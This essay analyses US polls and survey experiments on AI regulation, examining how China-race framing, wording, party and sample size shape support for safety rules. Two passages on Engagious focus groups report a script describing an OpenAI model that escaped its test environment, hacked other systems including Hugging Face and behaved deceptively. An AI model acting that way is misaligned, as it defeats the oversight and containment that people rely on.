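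Other polls have set caution against innovation or faster development rather than a lead over China. A second Fox poll asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked adults whether the government should maintain safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters about "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*).

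The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *AI Toplines* (2026) includes two consecutive questions that set government safety review against a lighter approach. The first begins with the argument that the government should help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", and the second begins with a warning about red tape and slower innovation.

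| Poll | Alternative to caution | Rival mentioned | Stated cost of caution | Neither or unsure | Caution v. speed | Caution by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advance to keep the lead | China | None | 1% | 80–19 | Majorities of both |
| Balara, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | None | None | About 1% | 80–19 | D 83, R 77 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | AI as quickly as possible | None | Slower development | 11% | 80–9 | D 88, R 79 |
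| Change Research, March 2025 | Fewer rules | None | Slower innovation | 18% | 62–20 | Majorities of both |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Less strict rules | China | Possible loss of the lead | Not published | Majority for caution | More R for than against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Helping companies develop AI quickly | "Foreign competitors" | None | 12% | 69–19 | D 74, R 62 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Stepping in mainly after problems occur | None | Slower innovation | 12% | 68–20 | D 76, R 64 |
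| CBS News in Hendrix, September 2026 | Speeding up | None | None | 37% for current pace | 55–7 | D 68, R 41 |

Majorities for caution were about as large when the question mentioned a rival as when it didn't. Fox's result was 80% to 19% whether or not the question mentioned China. The AI Policy Institute's two questions also produced almost the same results, with a 12-point gap between the parties on each. However, the same people answered both questions in succession, and some may have repeated their first answer. The question about competitors also mentioned officials' fears of "serious national security risks", which could have offset any effect of mentioning competitors.

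The two Fox polls had identical totals, but the age pattern reversed. In May, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. In December, when the alternative was a lead over China, younger voters were more cautious than older ones. Pew found that 56% of people 65 and over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Mentioning China may therefore have made older voters more likely to favor speed, while something else in the December wording made younger voters more cautious. This explanation is a guess based on two polls taken five months apart.

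Polls that mention a downside of rules don't get consistent results either. Gallup and Change Research both told respondents that rules might slow AI down, and neither mentioned China, yet support for the rules was 80% in one poll and 62% in the other. One reason may be that Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules while Change Research asked about *strict* ones. Giving a reason for caution may affect answers at least as much as mentioning a downside. In September, 55% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Less than two weeks later, 77% told Quinnipiac University the same when the answer options included "until their safety can be evaluated".

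Offering a middle option can make the majority for caution look much smaller. The CBS poll has the lowest figure for caution in the table, 55%, but only 7% of respondents wanted companies to speed up. Another 37% chose the current pace, an option Fox didn't offer when it asked voters to choose between careful and rapid development.

### The same goal in different company

The alternative offered can affect the result more than any of these features. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred required safety measures for the most advanced models to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same people answered both questions, and the ban's description hardly changed between them. Quoting the 63% as support for a ban would leave out that most of the voters polled preferred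 a milder policy.

The Fox and AI Policy Institute questions also attach the lead over China to opposite policies, so neither measures how much people value the lead itself. Fox tied it to rapid development, and only 19% chose that option. The AI Policy Institute tied it to restriction, and 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. Democrats (77%) and Republicans (74%) gave similar answers.

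The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, which is good evidence that no single phrase created the majority. But all eight wordings came from the same organization, and none included the claim that a particular rule would put China ahead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations with its own interest in AI rules. The headline compares support for AI guardrails with the share of people who think it important to lead China in technology, but people can support both.

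### Why wording is not the only difference

Any two rows in the table differ in more than wording. Fox drew registered voters from a national voter file and reached them by phone or text, while the AI Policy Institute recruited likely voters from online panels that anyone can join. The margins of error, 3 points for Fox and 4.2 for the AI Policy Institute, combine to √(3² + 4.2²), or about 5 points. A difference smaller than that between the two polls could easily be due to chance, even if they had asked the same question on the same day.

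The two polls also asked different questions beforehand. Fox's respondents had just said whom they trusted to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's respondents had already answered three questions about safety review, one of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so the dangers of AI were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about foreign competitors.

In June 2024, according to TIME, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to being the first country to get extremely powerful AI. Its 2026 question on foreign competitors had a 12-point party gap. The 2024 question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave Republicans a national security reason for caution, so the two results don't show that the parties have moved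 apart. The 2024 poll also predates DeepSeek's r1 and the public argument over a slowdown, so it is a poor guide to opinion now.

Pollsters could remove all of these differences by asking a random half of their respondents a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without the mention. Fox has asked some questions of only half its sample before, so this would take little extra effort. With 500 people per version and support near 80%, the comparison would detect a difference of about seven points 80% of the time.

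### A poll that asked twice

The best-known figure for the effect of a China argument comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates conducted the survey with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. In May 2024, the firm asked 2,000 registered voters online whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development".

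The next question stated that slowing American AI "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader". Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership and 36% chose rapid AI development in the US. Respondents were then asked how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and 74% said they had no trust. Finally, they answered the first question again.

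| Group | Limits, before | Limits, after | As quickly as possible, before | As quickly as possible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Democrats | 64% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| Independents | 67% | 51% | 14% | 26% |

America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for restrictions, and acknowledges that rapid development is still a minority position. The shift is too big to be random wavering, which would move people in both directions. It's harder to say what caused it, because the pollsters describe no control group and no random assignment of wording or question order. They did send invitations at random within geographic areas, but that only affects who takes part.

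The repeated question began with the word "Now", a strong hint that the questions about China were supposed to matter. As in the polls on autonomous weapons, asking the same people twice could also have distorted the result, so the true effect of the argument could be smaller or larger than 16 points. Between their two answers, respondents heard no argument for limits, but they did hear that a slowdown could put China ahead and that China might break an agreement. Either claim could have caused the shift.

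The age differences suggest that the content of the argument mattered. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible barely changed among Generation Z voters, from 34% to 35%, but rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters. Generation Z was also much less worried about China, with 23% saying that China leading in AI was the greater risk and 53% saying that rapid American development was. If the hint alone had caused the shift, support among Generation Z should have risen too, unless younger voters respond less to hints in poll questions.

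The researchers could have made this an experiment by including a control group. They could have asked half the sample about China and the other half about an unrelated subject, then asked everyone the question about limits once. With 1,000 people per group, a 16-point effect would have been easy to detect.

### Wanting the lead and joint oversight

The share of Americans who count as caring about leadership in AI depends on the cutoff. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organization RAND, describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% rated American leadership a 10, and 72% rated it 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND asks whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win and answers with "a resounding yes", which describes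 the 37% who answered 10 better than those who answered 6.

Across these polls, most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and a large minority feel strongly about it. In Gallup's poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, 65% considered preserving the lead over China worthwhile, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. Pew's 43% and the AP-NORC figure of slightly under half count only people who called a US lead at least very important.

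Even so, RAND's respondents did not want the American government to oversee powerful AI alone. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the two most popular of six options were multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships. The other four were no oversight and control by the American government, another government or a single company. Respondents had rated American and Chinese dominance earlier in the survey, so they had already been thinking about the rivalry when they chose.

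The sample as a whole wanted the United States to lead and also trusted joint oversight. The same people may not hold both views, because much of the support for a multinational body could have come from those who cared least about American leadership. A cross-tabulation of the two answers would show how many people hold both. The 2018 experiment gives some reason to expect an overlap, since it found almost no relationship between support for military AI and support for cooperation with China.

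Support for working with other countries also depends on the options offered. In the May Fox poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans favored independence. Gallup asked a different question, about how to develop the technology, and 42% chose working with a broad coalition of friendly countries, 19% chose a small group of close allies and 14% chose working alone. Only 19% of Republicans wanted to work alone. Many who dislike coordinating with "other countries" may be happy to work with allies such as Britain or Japan.

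The AI Policy Institute's question on shared international safety standards included the argument that they would slow America down while China continued "developing AI without restrictions". Even so, 55% of respondents supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Democrats backed them by 55% to 28%, Republicans by 49% to 33% and independents by 60% to 16%. But the question's argument in favor was about "coordinating with allies", so respondents could support the standards without wanting any deal with China. The RAND survey's question about a multinational partnership is ambiguous in the same way. A follow-up question about China's membership would resolve this.

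## Whether the messages work differently on Democrats and Republicans

In poll after poll, Republicans attach more importance than Democrats to a lead over China. These polls measure how far apart the parties' views are, but they can't measure whether a message moves one party further than the other, so they don't show whether race messages work better on Republicans.

### Different opinions, different reactions

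Suppose researchers test the same AI race message in two invented electorates, each half Democratic and half Republican. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rate a law requiring safety tests.

| Electorate | Party | Control group | Read the race message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrats | 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.3 |
| A | Republicans | 4.6 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| B | Democrats | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
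| B | Republicans | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.6 |

In electorate A, the parties start one point apart and the message lowers both averages by 0.3 points, so its effect doesn't differ by party. In electorate B, the parties start with the same average and the message lowers only the Republican one, by 0.6 points. The average across both parties falls from 5.1 to 4.8 in each electorate, so if researchers publish only that average, readers can't tell whether the message moved both parties equally or only Republicans.

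If a pollster surveyed electorate B after everyone had heard the message, the party gap would be 0.6 points. Gaps in real polls may also come from earlier messages, but they can have other causes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, and that Republicans' views had since improved while Democrats' had worsened. Race messages and the change of president could both have contributed to that shift.

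Percentages can also make equal reactions look unequal, because the same shift in opinion changes fewer answers where support is already high. A shift as large as the one in the antitrust experiment would lower support from 90% to about 85% in one party but from 60% to about 50% in the other.

### The cost of splitting the sample

With 500 people per group split evenly between two parties, the difference in effect depends on four averages of 250 people each. Their variances add up, so its standard error is

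√(4/250) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations.

The study could reliably detect a difference between the messages' effects on Democrats and Republicans only if it was at least about 0.35 standard deviations, which is 2.8 times the standard error. It could detect an average effect across the whole sample as small as 0.18 standard deviations. The study is therefore about half as sensitive to a party difference as to an average effect, although the party difference is often smaller.

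If a message about an AI race lowers support for safety tests by 0.2 standard deviations among Republicans and 0.1 among Democrats, the average effect is 0.15. Researchers need about 700 people per experimental group to detect that average effect 80% of the time, but about 6,300 per group to detect the 0.1 difference between the parties just as reliably. With 500 per group, they would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

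The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains a rule of thumb based on the same arithmetic. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as party. Its standard error is twice that of the average effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times the sample. If the difference between the parties is also half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes another four times as many people, or 16 times the original sample.

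Researchers still report party differences from small samples, often because they find a significant effect in one party but not the other and don't test whether the two effects differ. If a message has the same effect on both parties, 0.18 standard deviations, and a study has 250 people from each party in each experimental group, each party's result will be significant about 52% of the time. About half of such studies would therefore find a significant effect in only one party by chance.

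Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons that so many published studies report interactions. It suggests that an even more common reason is that researchers who find no significant effect split the sample by one trait after another until one result is significant. Party is an obvious trait to try, along with age, education and nationalism.

Reports of no party difference are often just as weak. With 500 people per group and an estimated difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to +0.25 standard deviations. That result would be consistent with a message that moves Republicans by 0.2 standard deviations and Democrats not at all. The antitrust experiment, in which party made no significant difference, had groups of about this size.

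Low statistical power is normal in political science. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues collected over 16,000 statistical tests from about 2,000 articles. They estimated that the median analysis had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of the size its literature reports. A planned experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, would have 200 to 267 people in each of three groups. If its respondents were split evenly between two parties, it could reliably detect a difference in a message's effect between the parties only if that difference were at least about half a standard deviation.

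### China threats from Biden, Trump and experts

The most informative experiment on how Democrats and Republicans react to messages about China concerns foreign policy rather than AI regulation. For *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu surveyed 4,006 American adults in 2023 and analyzed the 3,335 who belonged to or leaned toward a party. They registered their analysis in advance.

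The control group read nothing. Everyone else read a report that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and using subsidies and trade policy to help its companies. The report called China the "top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness" but did not mention AI. One group read that the warning came from the Biden administration, another that it came from the Trump administration, and a third that it came from nonpartisan experts. Readers then wrote a few sentences about the report.

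All respondents rated four policies on a five-point scale. The table gives the effect of each version in points, calculated from the regression estimates in Yeung and Xu's appendix.

| Policy | Biden: Dem. | Biden: Rep. | Trump: Dem. | Trump: Rep. | Experts: Dem. | Experts: Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More military spending | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Less scientific exchange with China | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
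| Less trade with China | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Money for strategic industries | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

All 24 effects are positive. This is good evidence about their direction, although the results are not independent because the same people rated all four policies. Yeung and Xu conclude that the parties moved in parallel and that a warning from the other party's president did not backfire.

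The evidence that the parties moved by similar amounts is weaker. The effects average 0.17 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, while the smallest difference between the parties that the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.3 points. If a message had moved one party three times as far as the other, by 0.26 points versus 0.09, the experiment would have missed the difference about two times in three.

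Only one of the twelve differences in effect between Democrats and Republicans was statistically significant. The Biden warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats, who had favored such restrictions less, so it narrowed the gap between the parties. If the messages worked equally well on both parties, twelve independent tests would still have about a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference.

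The table also suggests that people respond more to their own side's president. On average, Democrats moved 0.20 points for Biden and 0.11 for Trump, while Republicans moved 0.22 for Trump and 0.12 for Biden. With both parties combined, the pattern holds for all four policies, but for each policy it is at most about two standard errors from zero. It was noticed only after the results were in, so it needs a new test. When experts gave the warning, Democrats moved about twice as far as Republicans, the opposite of what the opinion polls might suggest, though this difference is also uncertain.

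The warnings changed which policies people wanted without making them see China as more of a threat. On a seven-point scale, readers rated China's threat to the United States about the same as the control group did. Yeung and Xu think most people were already too worried for the scale to register much more. The warnings may therefore have worked by reminding people of China just before they rated the policies. If so, a familiar message about an AI race could also change answers without giving people new information.

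That may help explain why the pro-nationalist article in the 2018 experiment failed to raise support for military AI. The control group in that experiment had also just read about the arms race, so everyone had received the reminder. Yeung and Xu's control group received no reminder, but it also had no writing task, so some of the effect in their study could come from having to think about China for a few minutes.

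The 671 independents in the survey reacted much as partisans did on three of the policies, but their support for military spending did not appear to change. Both results are imprecise because each group had fewer than 200 independents.

None of the warnings made Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. Yeung and Xu measured hostility in four ways: ratings from 0 to 100, words such as "selfish" or "honest", trust in the other party, and comfort with having its supporters as friends, neighbors or in-laws. Schwartz and Tierney (2025) likewise found in *Us And Them* that even a vivid threat from China did not reduce polarization by itself. Polarization fell when respondents also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat, but those respondents became more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China.

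### When Trump was president

Yeung and Xu based their experiment on one that Myrick ran in June 2019 with 2,500 Americans and published in 2021. Myrick found signs that the messenger could divide the parties. When nonpartisan experts described the threat from China, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on how threatening China was. When the same description came from the Trump administration, Republicans saw more of a threat and Democrats didn't change their minds.

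Myrick describes the party gap as six times as large under Trump's name as under the experts'. In the control group, the gap was about half a point on the seven-point scale, which was three times the gap with the experts and half the gap with Trump. The gaps were therefore roughly 0.2 points with the experts and 1 point with Trump. The ratio is high partly because the smaller gap is close to zero, but a difference of 0.8 points is still large for an experiment of this kind.

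The effect on policy support was less certain. Trump's name widened the party gap in support for using military force by about nine percentage points, with a standard error of roughly five points if about four in five respondents identified with a party.

Yeung and Xu attribute the different results to a change in opinion. Between 2019 and 2023, average agreement in the control groups that China is a threat rose from 4.2 to 5.1 among Democrats and from 4.7 to 5.7 among Republicans. People who already believe something may accept it even from a politician they dislike. In support, Yeung and Xu cite Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, who found that partisans accepted arguments on 24 policy issues about as readily whether or not they learned that their own leader disagreed.

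They also considered whether their milder policies, such as subsidies rather than military force, explain the contrast. They think the policies don't, because the parties disagreed about as much on one set as on the other. The wording of the policies also can't explain the result on perceived threat, since both surveys asked about threat in the same words.

Trump's position had also changed. In 2019 he was president, his statements on China were part of daily partisan conflict, and respondents saw a photograph of him. By 2023 his administration's reports were several years old. Trump is now president again and argues for an AI race himself, so the 2019 experiment is closer to current conditions in this respect, though the 2023 experiment is probably closer on public views of China.

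### Civil liberties and the source of a warning

*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 3,281 Americans that used almost the same warning as Myrick. Respondents read that the warning came from a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. They then answered six questions about restrictions meant to protect security, three of them about social media and foreign software.

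These questions are somewhat closer to AI policy than military spending is, because some of the restrictions would apply to technology that Americans use. But the experiment tests only whether the think tank's party matters. It can't show whether news of a threat from China makes people accept restrictions, because everyone read the warning.

Bin Oslan expected people to accept restrictions more readily after a warning from their own side. The results were mixed. When the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank instead of a nonpartisan one, Republicans were about 0.4 points less favorable, on a seven-point scale, to politicians who would ban certain social media platforms, while Democrats hardly changed. Republican support for official inspection of social media content fell by nearly as much. Both declines fit the prediction.

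In a third result, by contrast, a warning from a Republican-leaning think tank left Republicans less willing than Democrats to let the president ignore the Supreme Court. Bin Oslan suggests that mentioning a party reminded people that the president was Joe Biden.

These three were the only significant results among the twelve tests of whether party changed a source's effect. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the article also treats some weaker results as party differences. For example, it says the parties diverged on inspecting social media content whether the think tank leaned Democratic or Republican. The gap between the parties became significant with a Republican-leaning source, but the change in the gap was not significant (0.27 points, standard error 0.17).

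Democrats and Republicans disagreed strongly about limiting immigration from countries such as China, but changing the source of the warning had about the same effect on both. Republicans were 1.4 points more favorable to limits than Democrats after the nonpartisan warning, 1.2 points after the Democratic-leaning one and 1.3 points after the Republican-leaning one.

### How far the parties agree about China

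Democrats and Republicans may react similarly to the messages only if they share a view of China. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) argue that the parties agree on China less than people in Washington assume. In December 2022 they asked 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts how much of a threat China's Belt and Road Initiative posed to American interests. The initiative finances ports, railways and other infrastructure around the world.

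On a scale from 0 to 6, Republicans rated the threat higher than Democrats did, by 0.28 points among the general public and 1.05 points among former policymakers. The second gap is substantial, but the first is weak evidence that ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagree about China. Many members of the public have probably never thought about the initiative, and their average rating was close to neutral. Their answers can't establish how they feel about Chinese AI.

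In the 2023 control group, which was asked about China in general, the party gap was larger, at about 0.6 points, but both parties were well above the middle of the scale. Both saw China as a threat but differed over how serious it was. This agreement was apparently enough for the same warning to move both parties in the same direction.

The gap among policymakers matters because most people hear about China from politicians and commentators. If Republican leaders see a much greater threat than Democratic leaders, the parties' voters will hear different messages. Their opinions could then diverge even if every voter would react to any single message in the same way.

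Lin and Ralston also tested a message close to a cooperative framing, though the speaker was Chinese. Some respondents read that China's foreign minister had said everyone, including the United States, could gain from the initiative. Others read a demand that China be treated fairly, and a control group read neither. The message of mutual gain lowered perceived threat by about half a point among Republican experts, while the demand for fairness raised it by about 0.23 points among the general public.

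In Lin and Ralston's study, a message reassured Republican experts, which is encouraging for anyone seeking support on the right for an AI agreement. But Lin and Ralston report no direct test of whether it reassured Republicans more than Democrats, and experts may react differently from voters.

### AI messages and AI experiments

These experiments suggest that a race message would push Democrats and Republicans in the same direction on policies aimed at China and on support for American industry. In the 2023 experiment, the largest average effect was on financial support for strategic industries, a policy that Democrats and Republicans initially supported equally. Public money for data centers or chip factories is a close equivalent in AI policy.

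These studies provide much less evidence about AI safety rules, since none of them measured support for such rules. A message that uses the race with China to argue against safety rules claims both that China is a threat and that the rules would help China. Democrats may accept the first claim but reject the second. The message would then affect Democrats and Republicans differently on safety rules, even if race messages affect them similarly on military spending. The messenger would probably matter more too, since Trump and many of his opponents agree that America should beat China but disagree about what this requires of AI companies.

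Party positions on AI rules are also newer than those on defense or immigration. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislators, found broad early support for AI policy in both parties, partly because neither had an established position for members to follow. Majorities of voters in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. If party leaders settle into opposing positions, the same message could start to affect Democrats and Republicans differently.

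In Engagious's summer 2026 focus groups, conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and less persuaded by warnings about catastrophic AI from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risks more believable. A real incident may persuade people across parties more easily than a warning from a famous person. But the two rounds were weeks apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts.

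Few AI experiments give results by party, and the 2018 arms-race experiment did not. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that left-right ideology did not affect which kinds of AI rules people chose, but it pooled seven countries, so a difference between Democrats and Republicans might not show up in its results.

The exception is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes efforts to block state AI laws. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, and asked respondents whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI regulation,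 and those in the six states with larger samples were more negative.

This experiment concerns AI regulation, but it tested policy positions without any argument about China. Respondents also had to predict their own votes, which people do poorly. Adding a sentence to half the descriptions, such as "because strict rules would let China take the lead", would have made the experiment a test of an AI race message.

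A dedicated test would need nearly 19,000 people, split among a race message, a cooperative message and a control group, to detect a party difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Varying the messenger would take more. Asking about ideology and similar traits beforehand helps a little. In the 2023 experiment, adjusting for such traits removed about a tenth of the unexplained spread in answers on military spending, which improved precision about as much as recruiting a quarter more respondents would have.

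## How far the results carry over to real debate

Even an experiment with 19,000 people would measure their opinions minutes after they read a single, unchallenged message. In politics, voters hear a message about an AI race from one side and a reply from the other, forget much of both, and then see news that an AI system has broken into someone's computers. Some of these differences should make messages weaker in real debate than in experiments, but others could make them stronger.

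### When the other side replies

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran some of the best-known experiments on competing messages. When participants read two strong, opposing arguments at the same time, the effects tended to cancel out. Persuasion was still possible when messages competed, and in Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments, on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, the quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it.

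The effect of a race message should therefore depend on how the other side replies. The sentence about foreign companies lowered support for antitrust law by 10 points, but respondents saw no reply to it. A supporter of AI safety tests could reply that the tests would also cover Chinese models sold in America, or that they would delay American companies by only a few weeks. If voters found the reply as convincing as the warning, most of the effect might disappear. No published experiment appears to have tested a race message together with a reply like these.

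The closest test used competing messages about AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", and some read both claims. Respondents rated their support for developing AI, for funding AI research with public money and for banning AI. The researchers reverse-scored the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4.

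| Message | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 469 | 2.50 |
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Danger | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

People who read both claims ended up close to the control group, which is consistent with Chong and Druckman's work. But neither claim had a detectable effect on its own, so there was little effect for the other to offset. The only significant difference was between the progress and danger groups (0.18 points, or just under 0.2 standard deviations). Neither claim mentioned another country, and only the question about a ban concerned restricting AI.

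Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. On average, the pictures made no detectable difference, but their effect depended on the words. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress claim appeared with pictures of Siri and an Amazon speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, when the danger claim appeared with villains from the Terminator and Avengers films. That gap of 0.48 points is large, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations with about 120 people each. The result is still a reason to suspect that text-only experiments underestimate the effect of television ads, which can put a menacing picture next to a menacing claim.

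### Weeks later

In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby measured how long persuasion lasts. They randomly assigned members of the public and a separate sample of elites to read one of five op-eds or none, and surveyed them again over the following month. The op-eds moved opinion on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects were still detectable a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts.

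Evidence that op-eds can have lasting effects may not apply to a single sentence about China, because an op-ed gives readers a whole argument to remember. The 2018 arms-race experiment and the 2020 experiment on progress and danger both measured opinion only in the session in which people read the messages.

Lasting effects also depend on what people hear next. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks, and the messages no longer cancelled out. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

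Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) criticized framing research for measuring opinion at a single moment, whereas real campaigns take place over time. In their own experiment, on health care, participants who could choose what else to read were influenced most by the first message. They looked for articles that agreed with it and resisted later arguments against it.

Campaigners could draw opposite lessons about timing from these findings. An ad that interrupts a football game reaches people who didn't choose it, so it should work best shortly before a decision. The website warning that SB 1047 would help China went up while California was still considering the bill. But people who follow AI closely pick their own sources, and many of them first heard the race story years ago. A cooperative message may now have trouble reaching them.

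Measuring how much a framing effect fades requires a large sample. Researchers need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the effect remains a month later, they need about 1,570 per group in the second survey for the same chance of detecting it. If only 60% of participants return, they have to start with about 2,600 per group.

### A control group that has heard it all before

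People in the control group may have seen many messages about an AI race before the survey. Suppose such a message lowers support for safety tests by 10 percentage points among people who have never heard it and has no effect on people who have. If some participants have already heard it, the experiment will measure an average drop of less than 10 points, because their support fell before the survey.

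| Share who already know the message | Effect the experiment finds | Effect already in both groups' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 2 points | 8 points |

In the bottom row, the message has lowered support for safety tests by 8 points across the country, but the experiment shows an effect of only 2 points. The 2-point figure is useful to a campaigner deciding whether to pay for one more ad, but it doesn't measure how far years of race messages have moved the public.

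In real debate, the effects of hearing an argument fade, and a reminder can bring them back, as the 2023 warnings about China may have done. Even so, a weak experimental result becomes harder to interpret as more people learn the argument.

Fewer people had heard the AI race argument in 2018 than have now. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, analyzed 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019. About 4% framed AI as a matter of international competition, compared with about 13% of posts on AI by members of Congress. People who posted about AI were presumably more interested in it than most voters were, so most voters had probably come across the race argument even less often. Americans have since heard years of ads and speeches about the race. Familiarity with the argument would be a better explanation for a null result in 2026 than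 for the one in 2018, when all the participants had just read about an arms race as part of the experiment.

Familiarity also complicates comparisons between the two framings. The case for a deal with China has had less money behind it, so it is probably new to more people. If a cooperative message moved opinion further than a race message in a survey today, that might be because the race message had already persuaded most of the people it could. Researchers could run a separate survey some weeks earlier to ask which arguments people had heard, then compare the messages among those who knew neither. Those people would follow politics less than average, so the result would describe only part of the public.

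### When something happens

Events can make a familiar argument believable. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran dial tests with focus groups, in which participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. Participants in the first round thought executives' warnings were conjecture, but those in the second were persuaded by the story of an escaped OpenAI model that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

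Engagious did not randomize the groups, and the incident was not the only change between the two rounds. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or other news in the weeks between, could have made listeners more receptive.

The incident changed what people believed about AI more clearly than what they wanted the government to do. Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and government tests of AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Beliefs also moved much further than policy views in the experiment on AI and the environment.

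The groups also heard a script against regulation, but the weak arguments Engagious lists from it are about miracles in health, food production and the economy, not China. We therefore can't tell from these groups whether a real incident would defeat a race message. The hacking model was American, which suits an argument for American safety rules. If it had been Chinese, a speaker could have used the incident to argue for either joint limits or a faster race. Researchers can't randomize an incident, but they could randomly vary the model's nationality in an otherwise identical account.

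A larger change in opinion followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

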